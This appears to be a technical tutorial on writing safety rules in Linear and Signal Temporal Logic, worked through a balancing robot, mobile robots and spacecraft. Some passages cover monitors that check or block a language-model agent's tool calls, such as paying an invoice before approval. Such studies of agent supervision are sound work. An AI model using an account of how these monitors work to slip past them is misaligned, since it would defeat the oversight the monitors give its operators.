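# Writing safety rules for autonomous systems in Linear Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic

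## What a temporal-logic rule is and what it is checked against

Temporal logics are formal languages for stating rules about how a system behaves over time. Engineers use them to write requirements such as "do not let the robot fall over" or "after a stumble, be upright again within two seconds" in a form that a computer can check, either against a recording of what the system did or against a mathematical model of everything it could do. Two are widely used for robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) treats a run of the system as a sequence of steps, and its rules combine statements that are true or false at each step. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) treats a run as a set of quantities that vary continuously, such as an angle or a distance, and its rules can contain numbers and deadlines.

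A temporal-logic rule is a specification. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the word broadly for a precise expression of what a robot must do, should preferably do and must not do. An LTL or STL formula is a specification in a stricter sense, because a run either satisfies or violates it.

### From an English sentence to a testable rule

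Colleagues working on a small robot that balances upright would understand the rule "do not let the system fall over". To test it, they must first decide which quantity to observe, what value counts as a fall, how long the rule applies and in which surroundings.

Whether a robot has fallen can depend on which quantity is measured. A contact sensor registers a fall when the robot's body touches the floor, and a tilt sensor registers one when the body leans too far. A robot that has toppled and stuck against a wall at 60 degrees has fallen according to the tilt sensor but not the contact sensor. Suppose the tester picks tilt, measured as an absolute angle from the vertical so that leaning forwards and leaning backwards count alike. The tester then needs a threshold, and here the robot counts as fallen only above 45 degrees. The English sentence doesn't specify this threshold or the period to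 be tested. The period matters because a robot that topples in the fifth second passes a four-second test but fails a test of its whole working life.

The surroundings are the easiest of these choices to forget. A hard enough shove will topple any balancing robot, so no design can meet a rule against falling that sets no limit on shoves. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America note that "never crash" is likewise not a sufficient requirement for an automated car when another road user may behave adversarially, so the engineer has to state the exceptions ("unless what?"). *Specification & Temporal Logic* (Hsu, 2011), a lecture based on material by Edward Lee and Sanjit Seshia, defines a design as correct when it meets its specification in its operating environment.

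A tester can put the limit on pushes in the test plan or in the formula. The test plan might allow only level floors and pushes below a certain force. The formula can include the limit because, as Tumova and colleagues point out, the basic statements of LTL can describe the surroundings as well as the robot. For example, "there is a cup on the table" is true or false wherever the robot is. The rule could therefore read "if no push exceeds the limit, the robot never falls". Leaving the limit in the test plan keeps the formula short, but someone who reads only the formula will not know that the limit exists.

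### What a run leaves behind

The system is the thing under test, here the robot together with its control software. The environment is whatever acts on it from outside: the floor, the pushes, a load that someone places on top. The state is the set of values that, together with the input from the environment, determines what can happen next. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, writes this as

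v′ = f(v, u),

where v is the current state, u the current input and v′ the state that follows. For the balancing robot, v has to include at least the tilt and the speed at which the tilt is changing, because a robot at 38 degrees that is swinging back up has a different future from one at 38 degrees that is still going down. Testers often do not have f. With some systems, as Ničković notes, they can only feed in inputs and observe the behaviour that results.

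A trace records one run as a sequence of states or sampled values. The following invented trace gives the robot's tilt every half second for four seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Fallen (above 45)? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The robot leans further and further for a second and a half, reaches 38 degrees, and recovers. LTL and STL represent this record differently.

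LTL starts from atomic propositions, indivisible statements that are true or false at each step. The example has one, "fallen". A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it, and an LTL formula is evaluated only on those sets. Since "fallen" is false throughout, the robot's run becomes a sequence of nine empty sets, and the alarming sample at 1.5 seconds is identical to the calm one at 4 seconds. There is also more than one way to define a step. Tumova and colleagues first define a new step as a moment when the set of true propositions changes, which would reduce this whole run to a single step. They then mention sampling at fixed intervals as a common alternative. Both definitions give the same result for "never fallen", but they can give different results for a rule about what must hold at the next step.

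STL starts from signals, which are real-valued quantities that change over time, such as the location and velocity of an aircraft in flight (Bartocci 2018). Mathematically, a signal is a function from times to values, and Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, define a signal of finite length as one that exists only from time 0 up to some end point. The table gives only nine points of such a function. The robot could have passed 45 degrees between the samples at 1.5 and 2 seconds if it gained more than 7 degrees and lost more than 15 within that half second. This may be physically implausible for a given machine, but it is consistent with the table. Ničković illustrates how shifting the sampling points a little can make a threshold crossing vanish from the record.

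In STL, a predicate is a basic statement that compares a signal with a number, such as "tilt is at most 45 degrees". In the standard form that Tumova and colleagues give, a predicate is true whenever a function μ of the state is at least zero. For the robot, μ is 45 minus the tilt, which is 7 at the worst sample and 43 at the last. The predicate turns a curve into a series of true and false values, and the temporal operators then apply to these values much as they do in LTL. Robustness, which measures the margin by which a run keeps or breaks a rule, is calculated from the values of μ.

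The right description of a system depends on the question being asked. Ničković's example is a NAND gate, a circuit component whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. To check a circuit's logic, one can treat the gate as a truth table that applies once per clock cycle. To check its timing, one must also include a delay of between 1 and 3 time units. To check power consumption, one needs the transistors and resistors, with real-valued voltages and currents. LTL suits the truth table, and STL suits the voltages and currents. The same choice arises with robots. Little is lost by treating "the robot is in the kitchen" as a proposition, but "the robot is fallen" hides an angle that a tester may well want to see.

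### The rule in each logic

In LTL the rule is

G(not fallen).

G stands for "globally" and people usually read it as "always", so the formula means "at every step of the run, the robot is not fallen". As the course notes *Temporal logics* point out, the temporal operators concern positions in a sequence, not time on a wall clock. The formula would be the same if the samples came every half second or every half hour.

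In STL the rule is

G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45).

The rule means "at every moment from 0 to 4 seconds after the start, the tilt is at most 45 degrees". The brackets hold the time window in seconds.

The sampled trace satisfies both rules, but they differ in two ways that matter to a tester. First, the STL rule ends at four seconds, while the LTL rule has no end. The standard definition of LTL evaluates a formula on an infinite sequence, and the nine samples are only the beginning of one. Second, the STL formula includes the threshold of 45, so anyone reading it can see the number and object to it. The LTL threshold is inside the labelling function, usually in a line of code. If a colleague changes that line to 60, the meaning of G(not fallen) changes even though the formula stays the same.

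### One run and all runs

A formula applies to a single trace. By convention, it is evaluated at the start of the trace, and a complete trace either satisfies it or does not. *Automata and Temporal Logic* (Nenzi, 2024) gives the usual definition for a whole system, which meets a requirement if all its behaviours do.

Ničković expresses both notions in terms of sets. L(φ) is the set of all traces that keep the formula φ, and L(S) is the set of all traces that the system S can produce. A trace w keeps the rule when w ∈ L(φ). The system satisfies the rule when L(S) ⊆ L(φ), meaning that every trace it can produce keeps the rule.

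One trace with a tilt of 50 degrees would show that the robot does not satisfy G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45), however many good runs came before it. The trace in the table shows only that one run was good. Negation also works differently for a single run than for the robot as a whole. A complete run that violates "never fallen" must satisfy "fallen at some point", but a robot that survives gentle pushes and topples under hard ones satisfies neither formula, because it has runs that violate each one. L(S) depends on the environment as well as the machine. Allowing harder pushes adds traces to the set, so a robot that satisfied its specification last week may fail to satisfy it today with no change to its software.

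### Where the two logics came from

LTL came from the study of computer programs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the classical account of correctness covered programs that compute a result and stop, but not operating systems and real-time programs, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation". A balancing controller is also a program of this kind. Pnueli argued that the important requirements on such programs could be reduced to invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation is always followed sooner or later by another, as when an operating system grants a request. To express these requirements, Pnueli adapted a tense logic from philosophical logic, with G for what holds at all future times and F for what holds at some future time.

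Pnueli's 1977 paper modelled a system very generally, as a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. Pnueli remarked that the model covered programs that manipulate physical objects, such as robot-driving programs. Earlier work by Pnueli and Nissim Francez had used explicit clock variables to handle quantitative time, but Pnueli now considered them too powerful for the purpose. The 1977 paper deliberately did not address whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, although that difference is critical for a robot that must catch itself before it hits the floor.

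Other researchers later attached time windows to the operators, in logics such as Metric Temporal Logic. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL, which added numerical predicates over real-valued signals. Their main application was analog and mixed-signal circuits. Proof was feasible only for small designs, so the practical alternative was to check each simulation trace against a formula. Even simulation was slow; Ničković cites 24 hours for one memory interface and 336 hours for another circuit. One of their examples requires a signal's absolute value to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. If the signal were a tilt angle and the trigger a stumble, this would be a rule about recovering balance.

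Robotics researchers have often used the logics in the opposite direction, starting from a formula and computing a plan or controller that satisfies it. They call this synthesis. Tumova and colleagues cite LTLMoP, a 2010 tool that let users state a robot's goals in structured English and translated them into logic, and more recent work that applied LTL to rearranging objects, scooping soup and wiping surfaces. In validation, which checks whether a finished system behaves acceptably, researchers adopted STL to define failure. Programs that search for failures now compete on shared benchmarks in the ARCH-COMP competition. In the automatic transmission benchmark, the vehicle starts at rest and the search program chooses the throttle and brake inputs.

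*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, also covers the subject. MIT Press scheduled it for November 2026. According to Penguin Random House's catalogue, the book presents a common framework for formulating validation problems, then sampling-based methods for finding failures and estimating their probability, and then formal methods for reachability analysis (working out which states a system can get into), explainability and runtime monitoring.

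### Four uses of a specification

In monitoring, a program reads the trace of one run and reports whether the rule is kept, broken or still undecided. Falsification searches for a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding an initial condition and an admissible input that make a given model break a given STL formula. Failure-probability estimation approximates how often the system breaks the rule when its environment varies in a stated way. Verification tries to prove that no possible run of a model breaks the rule, and model checking does this with an algorithm.

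*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats falsification and probability estimation as separate tasks. For example, a search might find one precisely timed double shove that topples the balancing robot. This shows that the robot can fall, but not whether it will fall once a day or once a century. To estimate the rate, the tester must also specify how often shoves of each strength occur in the robot's environment, because G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45) does not contain that information.

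A monitor needs only the trace, falsification needs a system or simulator that the tester can run again with other inputs, and a proof needs a mathematical model, which may leave out things that cause the real robot to fail, such as a loose wheel or a wet floor. The choice of logic also matters for proofs. Pnueli showed in 1977 that an algorithm can always decide whether a formula of his logic holds for a system with finitely many states. Tumova and colleagues note that the verification problem for STL over continuous signals is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

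## Writing a rule in Linear Temporal Logic

The formula G(not fallen) uses one proposition and one temporal operator. Rules about recovery, task order or permission need more operators, all of which can be defined from four: not, and, X (next) and U (until).

### Syntax and satisfaction

Every atomic proposition is an LTL formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are

not φ,  φ and ψ,  X φ,  φ U ψ.

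The other logical connectives are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" stands for not(not φ and not ψ). "φ → ψ", read "if φ then ψ", stands for not(φ and not ψ), so it is true at every step where φ is false.

LTL interprets a formula over an infinite sequence σ = σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i. The notation σ, i ⊨ φ means that φ holds at step i of σ. Tumova and colleagues give these clauses:

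- σ, i ⊨ a, for a proposition a, exactly when a ∈ σᵢ.
- σ, i ⊨ not φ exactly when φ does not hold at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ and ψ exactly when φ and ψ both hold at step i.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is a step j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

The trace as a whole keeps φ when φ holds at step 0.

Two details in the clause for U affect real rules. First, j may equal i, so φ U ψ holds at step i whenever ψ does, even if φ does not. Second, φ has to hold only at the steps before j, and may be true or false at j itself.

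F and G can be defined using U. F φ, "eventually φ", is shorthand for true U φ. Since "true" holds at every step, the condition on the steps before j is always met, so F φ requires only that φ holds at some step from i onwards. G φ, "always φ", is shorthand for not F(not φ), which means that φ holds at every step from i onwards. Both operators include the current step.

Sampling the balancing robot's tilt once a second instead of every half second gives 5, 24, 30, 6 and 2 degrees. The robot is "leaning" when its tilt is above 20 degrees and "upright" when its tilt is at most 10. LTL needs an infinite sequence, so we assume the robot then stays at 2 degrees, with step 4 repeating forever. (Finite-trace versions of LTL don't need this assumption.) Two candidate rules are G(leaning → F upright), "whenever the robot leans, it is eventually upright again", and G(leaning → X upright), "whenever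 the robot leans, it is upright at the next step". The table applies the clauses to each rule, starting with the innermost subformulas.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (repeats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 5 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| leaning | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| upright | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| F upright | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| leaning → F upright | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
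| **G(leaning → F upright)** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X upright | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| leaning → X upright | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **G(leaning → X upright)** | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

At step 1, F upright holds because the robot is upright at step 3, which satisfies the clause with j = 3. X upright fails at step 1 because the robot is still leaning at step 2. G(leaning → X upright) is therefore false at step 1, and also at step 0 because G covers all later steps. The same formula is true from step 2 onwards because none of the four operators depends on earlier steps. The verdict on the trace is the entry under step 0, so the robot keeps the rule with F and breaks the rule with X.

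### Five common patterns

Most rules are variations on a few patterns. In the table, each word in a trace is one step, and "forever" means that the last step or group of steps repeats without end.

| Pattern | Rule in English | Formula | A trace that keeps it | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The robot never falls. | G(not fallen) | upright, leaning, then upright forever | upright, leaning, then fallen forever |
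| Response | Whenever the robot leans, it gets upright again. | G(leaning → F upright) | upright, leaning, leaning, then upright forever | upright, then leaning forever |
| Order | The robot stays out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. | (not office) U kitchen | lab, kitchen, then office forever | lab, office, then kitchen forever |
| Recurrence | The robot keeps returning to its charger. | GF charger | charger, lab, forever | charger, lab, charger, then lab forever |
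| Settling | The robot wobbles for a while at most and then stays upright. | FG upright | leaning, upright, leaning, then upright forever | upright, leaning, forever |

The response pattern requires both temporal operators. The lecture notes *Temporal logics* use a vending machine to show why. The implication paid → delivered, on its own, would require the drink to arrive in the same state as the payment. F allows it to arrive later, and G applies the rule to every payment. Without G, the implication would apply only at step 0. The pattern doesn't pair triggers with responses one to one. If someone shoves the robot twice and it recovers once, after the second shove, the run satisfies G(shoved → F upright). Similarly, a vending machine could satisfy the rule by delivering one drink for two payments.

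Order is harder to get right. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, discuss the instruction to visit the kitchen and the office. It could mean "in either order" or "kitchen first". An expert who wants the kitchen first might write F(kitchen and F office), which requires a visit to the kitchen and then, at that point or later, one to the office. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again keeps this formula too. The repair is to add the order pattern from the table:

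F(kitchen and F office) and ((not office) U kitchen).

A robot may still visit the kitchen several times before it goes to the office. Menghi and colleagues give a stricter pattern that forbids this.

Recurrence is written GF and settling is written FG. GF upright means that at every step, the robot is upright at that step or a later one. FG upright means that from some step on, the robot is always upright. A robot that rocks between leaning and upright forever satisfies GF upright but violates FG upright. Menghi and colleagues use recurrence for patrols, with one GF formula for each location. If a robot visits all three of its rooms once and then only moves between two of them, it has not patrolled the third.

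### How many real rules fit a pattern

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) surveys 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields such as hardware protocols, avionics, operating systems and databases, and matches 511 of them (92%) to a catalogue of eight patterns. Response was by far the most common, with 245 cases. Another 119 required something to hold throughout, and 85 required something never to happen; both are G formulas in LTL. Only 26 were order rules of the form "no P before S". The catalogue has no separate pattern for recurrence or settling, and lists 13 rules of the form "infinitely often P" under rules about what always holds.

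About 80% of the rules applied to the whole run. Restricting a rule to part of a run can make the formula much longer. One of the survey's examples allows an elevator to arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The LTL formula for this rule has five nested untils.

The 92% deserves some caution because Dwyer and colleagues designed the catalogue themselves and judged the matches by hand. They, their collaborators or their students also supplied 304 of the 555 specifications. The group wrote 139 of these after the catalogue existed, and all 139 fitted it. Without those, 372 of 416 still match, or 89%, so the result doesn't depend on them. But it describes what people write, which may differ from what they need. Within the group's own work, the share of rules restricted to part of a run rose from 5% before the catalogue to 33% afterwards. The earlier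 rules may have been simpler partly because more complicated ones were hard to write.

Later work on robots has had mixed results. Menghi and colleagues derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications with them, again 92%. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) tried the robot patterns on 116 requirements for spacecraft, rovers and similar machines. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern unchanged. Another 52 fitted a variation, and most of the kinds of variation involved operating modes. For example, Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, has to show a blue light while its microphone is on. The core of that rule is G(recording → blue light). A catalogue is therefore a good starting point, but a tester should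 expect to modify its patterns.

### Strong and weak until

An order rule also involves a decision about what happens if the awaited event never comes. Consider a software agent, a language model that acts by calling tools, which handles a company's invoices. It must not pay before a manager approves. The obvious formula is

(not pay) U approve.

According to the clause for U, there must be some step j at which "approve" holds. The formula therefore forbids early payment and also requires the approval to arrive. If the manager is on holiday and the agent waits, pays nothing and reports the delay, the agent breaks the rule. This ordinary U is known as strong until. To remove the requirement, add the case in which the agent never pays:

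((not pay) U approve) or G(not pay).

The usual shorthand is (not pay) W approve, where W stands for weak until.

| What happens | (not pay) U approve | (not pay) W approve |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves, then the agent pays | keeps | keeps |
| The manager approves, the agent never pays | keeps | keeps |
| The agent pays, then the manager approves | breaks | breaks |
| The agent pays, the manager never approves | breaks | breaks |
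| The manager never approves, the agent never pays | breaks | keeps |

Both weak and strong until are used in practice. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check the tool calls of software agents against formulas in a finite-trace version of LTL. They write "refund only after a policy check" with weak until, but another of their refund rules uses the strong form, which also requires an approval to occur. Etumi and colleagues chose weak until for the rule that a spacecraft that loses contact must keep trying to reconnect until the link is back. Strong until would require the attempt to succeed, which may be impossible.

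An agent can satisfy the weak form by doing nothing. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) present a system that blocks an agent's tool calls when they would violate a company's written procedures. One procedure for business travel forbids any booking before the agent has checked the distance, and they express it with weak until. Since an agent could check the distance and then stop, they use F to add a separate obligation that a booking must eventually succeed. The invoice agent's rules could likewise include F(payment confirmed) for invoices that the company wants to pay. Strong until would be a poor substitute because it requires the approval but leaves the payment optional, as the second row of the table shows. Using two formulas also makes the report more useful, because it shows whether the agent did something forbidden or left work unfinished.

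With either form, a single approval unlocks every later payment. Once "approve" has held at one step, the formula places no condition on the rest of the run, so an agent could pay ten invoices on the strength of one signature. One solution is to have separate propositions for each invoice. Anand and colleagues do this with travel routes, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. If all that matters is a fresh approval each time, the tester can add

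G(pay → X((not pay) W approve)),

which rules out another payment until another approval has come.

There is one more gap. The clause for U places no condition on "pay" at step j, so if the log puts an approval and a payment in the same step, both forms accept it. The order pattern of Dwyer and colleagues excludes this. In the invoice example it reads

F pay → ((not pay) U (approve and not pay)).

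Because of the opening F pay, a run without a payment satisfies the formula automatically. The second "not pay" requires the approval to come strictly before the payment.

### Labelling, and what "next" means

All these verdicts depend on how the labelling function defines each proposition. For a software agent, "approve" could mean that the agent asked for approval or that it received it. Xiao and colleagues have one predicate for calling a tool and another for a tool's result matching a given pattern. Their refund rule uses only the call predicate, so an agent that runs the policy check may issue the refund whatever the check returns. A rule that requires a positive result has to use the result predicate. Anand and colleagues make this distinction in their booking rules, which have separate propositions for attempted and confirmed bookings.

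For a mobile robot, the labelling usually divides a floor plan into regions. Tumova and colleagues' example has a kitchen, a lab, an office and a meeting room, and also a charger and the area within range of the wifi router. One path produces the sequence

{lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, …

where "room" is the meeting room. This trace records only changes. Their specification for the robot includes G(kitchen → X room), to make it visit the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. The trace keeps this rule because the step after "kitchen" is the next region that the robot enters.

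Suppose a recorder samples the same path every half second and the robot spends three seconds in the kitchen. The trace then contains about six kitchen steps in a row. The first is followed by another kitchen step, so the trace breaks G(kitchen → X room), although the robot drove the same route. X now means "at the next sample", so only a robot that left the kitchen within half a second could satisfy the rule. Planning software often divides a floor into small cells and records each cell the robot crosses. X then means "in the next cell", which is probably still in the kitchen.

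Recording only changes also has a weakness, because adding a proposition for one rule can change whether a run satisfies another. Suppose someone adds the proposition "battery low" for an unrelated rule, and the battery runs low while the robot is in the kitchen. The set of true propositions changes, so a new step begins with the robot still in the kitchen. The run now violates G(kitchen → X room), which it satisfied before "battery low" was added.

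The same problem affects rules that count visits. Menghi and colleagues give a pattern for "visit this location at most three times", which uses X to rule out four separate steps in the location. Four steps usually mean four visits in a trace of region changes, but in a sampled trace, a robot that enters once and stays for four samples breaks the rule.

The simplest protection is to avoid X. A formula is stutter-invariant if repeating any element of a trace, any number of times, never changes the verdict. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) cites a result by Peled and Wilke that the stutter-invariant properties in LTL are exactly those that a formula without X can express. The kitchen rule has such a formula:

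G(kitchen → (kitchen U room)).

Once in the kitchen, the robot must stay there until it is in the meeting room. The verdict on this rule is the same whether the robot's movement is recorded as changes, half-second samples or small cells, and the battery no longer affects it. Stutter-invariance doesn't help with events that the recorder misses, such as a dash through the office between two samples.

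Researchers who control robots in continuous time often omit the "next" operator, X. *An Abstraction-Free Method for Multi-Robot Temporal Logic Optimal Control Synthesis* (2019) leaves it out because visiting one region "right after" another would require instantaneous motion. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) also excludes it because it has no meaningful interpretation in continuous time.

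X is useful when a rule is about the steps themselves. Xiao and colleagues treat each action by the agent as one step and include a tool's reply in the step where the agent called the tool. X therefore means "the agent's next action", and a rule such as G(trigger → X tool) requires the agent to call a particular tool immediately after a trigger. If replies counted as separate steps, X would refer to the reply, and the rule would fail every time.

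X can also be used to describe events, even though the logic's propositions describe states. "The robot is fallen" is a state that can last for an hour, while "the robot falls" is a change, which *Events in Property Patterns* treats as an edge. A rule can express this change as (not fallen) and X fallen. No proposition can change from false to true at every step, because it would have to be both true and false at step 1.

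This use of X can easily go wrong in spacecraft requirements. Etumi and colleagues found many rules about mission phases, such as that the separation phase follows when the launch engines burn out. Their pattern requires the new phase at the next time point after the old one ends. One of the experts they interviewed objected that such transitions aren't always instantaneous and may need an intermediate "changing phases" step. A spacecraft that records this step would break the rule during a normal separation.

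### When LTL is the right choice

LTL works well when the states already fall into a few relevant categories and the rule concerns their order. For example, an agent has approval or lacks it, a robot is in the kitchen or elsewhere, and a craft is in safe mode or another mode. Tumova and colleagues also recommend LTL for high-level discrete tasks, and STL for continuous dynamics and quantities. LTL formulas can be short; Etumi and colleagues write the rule that Astrobee may not fly in keep-out zones as G(moving → not in zone).

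However, the labelling discards how far a state is from a limit, as "fallen" did with the robot's 38-degree lean. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the agent proposes a $50 refund when the limit is $42, so the proposition "amount within the limit" is false. It would be equally false for $43 or $5,000. A tester who wants to know which runs came close to the limit has to check the recorded values.

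Clock time disappears as well. A robot that takes an hour to get up keeps G(leaning → F upright). Several of Etumi and colleagues' experts wanted time limits that standard LTL lacks, for instance to let a robot enter a keep-out zone for a short, tolerable period. If the samples come at a fixed interval, a tester can imitate a deadline by counting steps. With half-second samples, "upright within two seconds" becomes

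G(leaning → (upright or X upright or XX upright or XXX upright or XXXX upright)).

The balancing robot's original trace, sampled every half second, just satisfies this rule. The robot first leans past 20 degrees at 1 second and is back to 6 degrees at 3 seconds, four steps later. If the recorder takes ten samples a second instead, four steps cover only 0.4 seconds, so the same two-second recovery violates the formula.

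## Writing a rule in Signal Temporal Logic

The LTL formula for "upright within two seconds" counted steps, so its verdict changed once the recorder took ten samples a second. An STL formula states the deadline in seconds and the angles in degrees. The tester still has to choose those numbers, and the verdict still depends on a recording that covers only some moments of the run.

### Syntax and satisfaction

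Every predicate μ ≥ 0, such as 45 − tilt ≥ 0, is an STL formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are

not φ,  φ and ψ,  φ U[a,b] ψ.

There is no X, because continuous time has no next moment. The notation x, t ⊨ φ means that φ holds for the signal x at time t. The clauses for "not" and "and" are the same as in LTL, and Tumova and colleagues define the other two as follows:

- x, t ⊨ (μ ≥ 0) exactly when μ(x(t)) ≥ 0.
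- x, t ⊨ φ U[a,b] ψ exactly when there is a time t″ from t + a to t + b with x, t″ ⊨ ψ, and x, t′ ⊨ φ for every t′ with t ≤ t′ < t″.

As in LTL, F and G are shorthand for formulas that use U. F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every moment in that interval. "Tilt is above 20" is the negation of the predicate "tilt is at most 20".

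The window is always measured from t, the time of evaluation. When one temporal operator is nested inside another, the inner window is therefore measured from each time at which the outer operator evaluates the inner one.

Definitions of "until" vary, so a tester should look up the one their tool implements. For example, (tilt ≤ 45) U[2,4] (tilt ≤ 10) means "don't fall until, at some moment between 2 and 4 seconds, the robot is upright". Under the clause above, a fall at 1 second breaks this rule. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) presents an STL evaluator for training neural networks, and its definition checks the left side only from the start of the window. A robot that fell at 1 second and was back up by 2 seconds would satisfy the rule under that definition. Adding G[0,2](tilt ≤ 45) as a separate condition removes this difference.

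The other variation is whether the left side must still hold at the moment the right side becomes true. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) requires this. Under that definition, no signal can satisfy (tilt > 10) U[0,4] (tilt ≤ 10), because the tilt would have to be above 10 and at most 10 at the same time.

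Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), which lies between LTL and STL, adds time windows to LTL's operators but keeps atomic propositions. A recovery rule might read G[0,2](leaning → F[0,2] upright), with the deadline in the formula and the angles in the labelling function. Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL) is a restricted version of MTL that forbids single-instant windows, such as F[2,2]. Maler and Ničković based STL on a part of MITL with bounded windows. Ničković points out that two runs whose predicates are true at the same moments get the same STL verdict, even if one peaks at 5 degrees and the other at 44. Robustness values also show the margin by which each run satisfies or violates the rule.

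### The recovery rule on the balancing trace

The rule against falling, G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45), would accept a robot that leans at 40 degrees for the whole test. A second rule can require recovery:

G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,w](tilt ≤ 10)).

The formula means "whenever the tilt is above 20 degrees during the first two seconds, it is at most 10 degrees at some moment within the next w seconds". The table shows the value of the bracketed part at each sample in the outer window. For now, we treat the samples as the whole signal.

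| Time t (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 30 |
| Above 20? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wait until tilt is at most 10 | – | – | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Bracket holds for w = 1 s? | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bracket holds for w = 2 s? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With w = 1, the inner window that opens at 1 second contains the tilts 24, 38 and 30. None is at most 10, so the trace breaks the rule. With w = 2, the same window extends to 3 seconds, where the tilt is 6, and the trace satisfies the rule, but only at the very end of the window. The window that opens at the first sample above 20 degrees is the hardest to satisfy because the tilt takes longest to fall to 10 degrees from there.

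The rule is weaker than it may look. It doesn't cover a stumble that begins after 2 seconds, and a robot that swings through the upright position and topples the other way would keep it. To require the robot to stay upright for a second, the tester can nest a third operator:

G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,2] G[0,1](tilt ≤ 10)).

The trace also satisfies this rule, because the tilt is 6, 3 and 2 degrees from 3 to 4 seconds. Ničković uses the same nesting for the circuit signal that must settle after a trigger: F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1). The full formula also requires |x| to stay below 6 throughout, which limits how far the signal can swing before it settles.

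### How long the record must be

A nested formula can refer to moments after its outer window closes. In the recovery rule, the outer window ends at 2 seconds, and an inner window starting then runs for another w seconds. The tester therefore needs 2 + 1 = 3 seconds of record for w = 1 and 2 + 2 = 4 seconds for w = 2. The balancing trace is exactly long enough for w = 2.

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, give a general calculation. Write D(φ) for the length of record that φ needs, often known as its horizon:

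- D is 0 for a predicate or its negation.
- D(φ and ψ) is the larger of D(φ) and D(ψ).
- D(φ U[a,b] ψ) is b plus the larger of D(φ) and D(ψ).
- D(F[a,b] φ) and D(G[a,b] φ) are both b + D(φ).

The horizon of nested temporal operators is the sum of their upper bounds, while formulas joined without nesting need only the longest of their horizons. A test that combines G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45) with the one-second recovery rule needs 4 seconds, the larger of 4 and 3. The version that requires the robot to stay upright for a second needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds. The four-second trace happened to be enough to settle that rule, but a robot that leaned at 2 seconds and got upright at 4 would need another second of recording.

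The sum can be much longer than the task's time limit. Chevallier and colleagues use the example of a medical robot that has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient and return to its dock. Their formula nests F[0,50] three times, with G[0,50](docked) at the centre, so its horizon is 200 seconds. The formula can still be evaluated on a 50-second run because their definition of G checks only the samples that exist. They intend G[0,50](docked) to mean that the robot stays docked for whatever time remains, and a single docked sample at the end of the run would satisfy it. A reader who doesn't know this convention would expect the robot to stay docked for 50 seconds.

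Under the same convention, a rule can pass only because the test was too short. Fainekos and Pappas note that G[3,4] p is true on a signal that lasts two seconds, whatever p is, because the signal has no values between 3 and 4 seconds that could violate p. If the balancing robot's recorder had stopped at 2 seconds, G[3,4](tilt ≤ 10) would have passed for this reason. Comparing the rule's horizon with the length of the record before the test prevents this mistake.

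### Where the numbers come from

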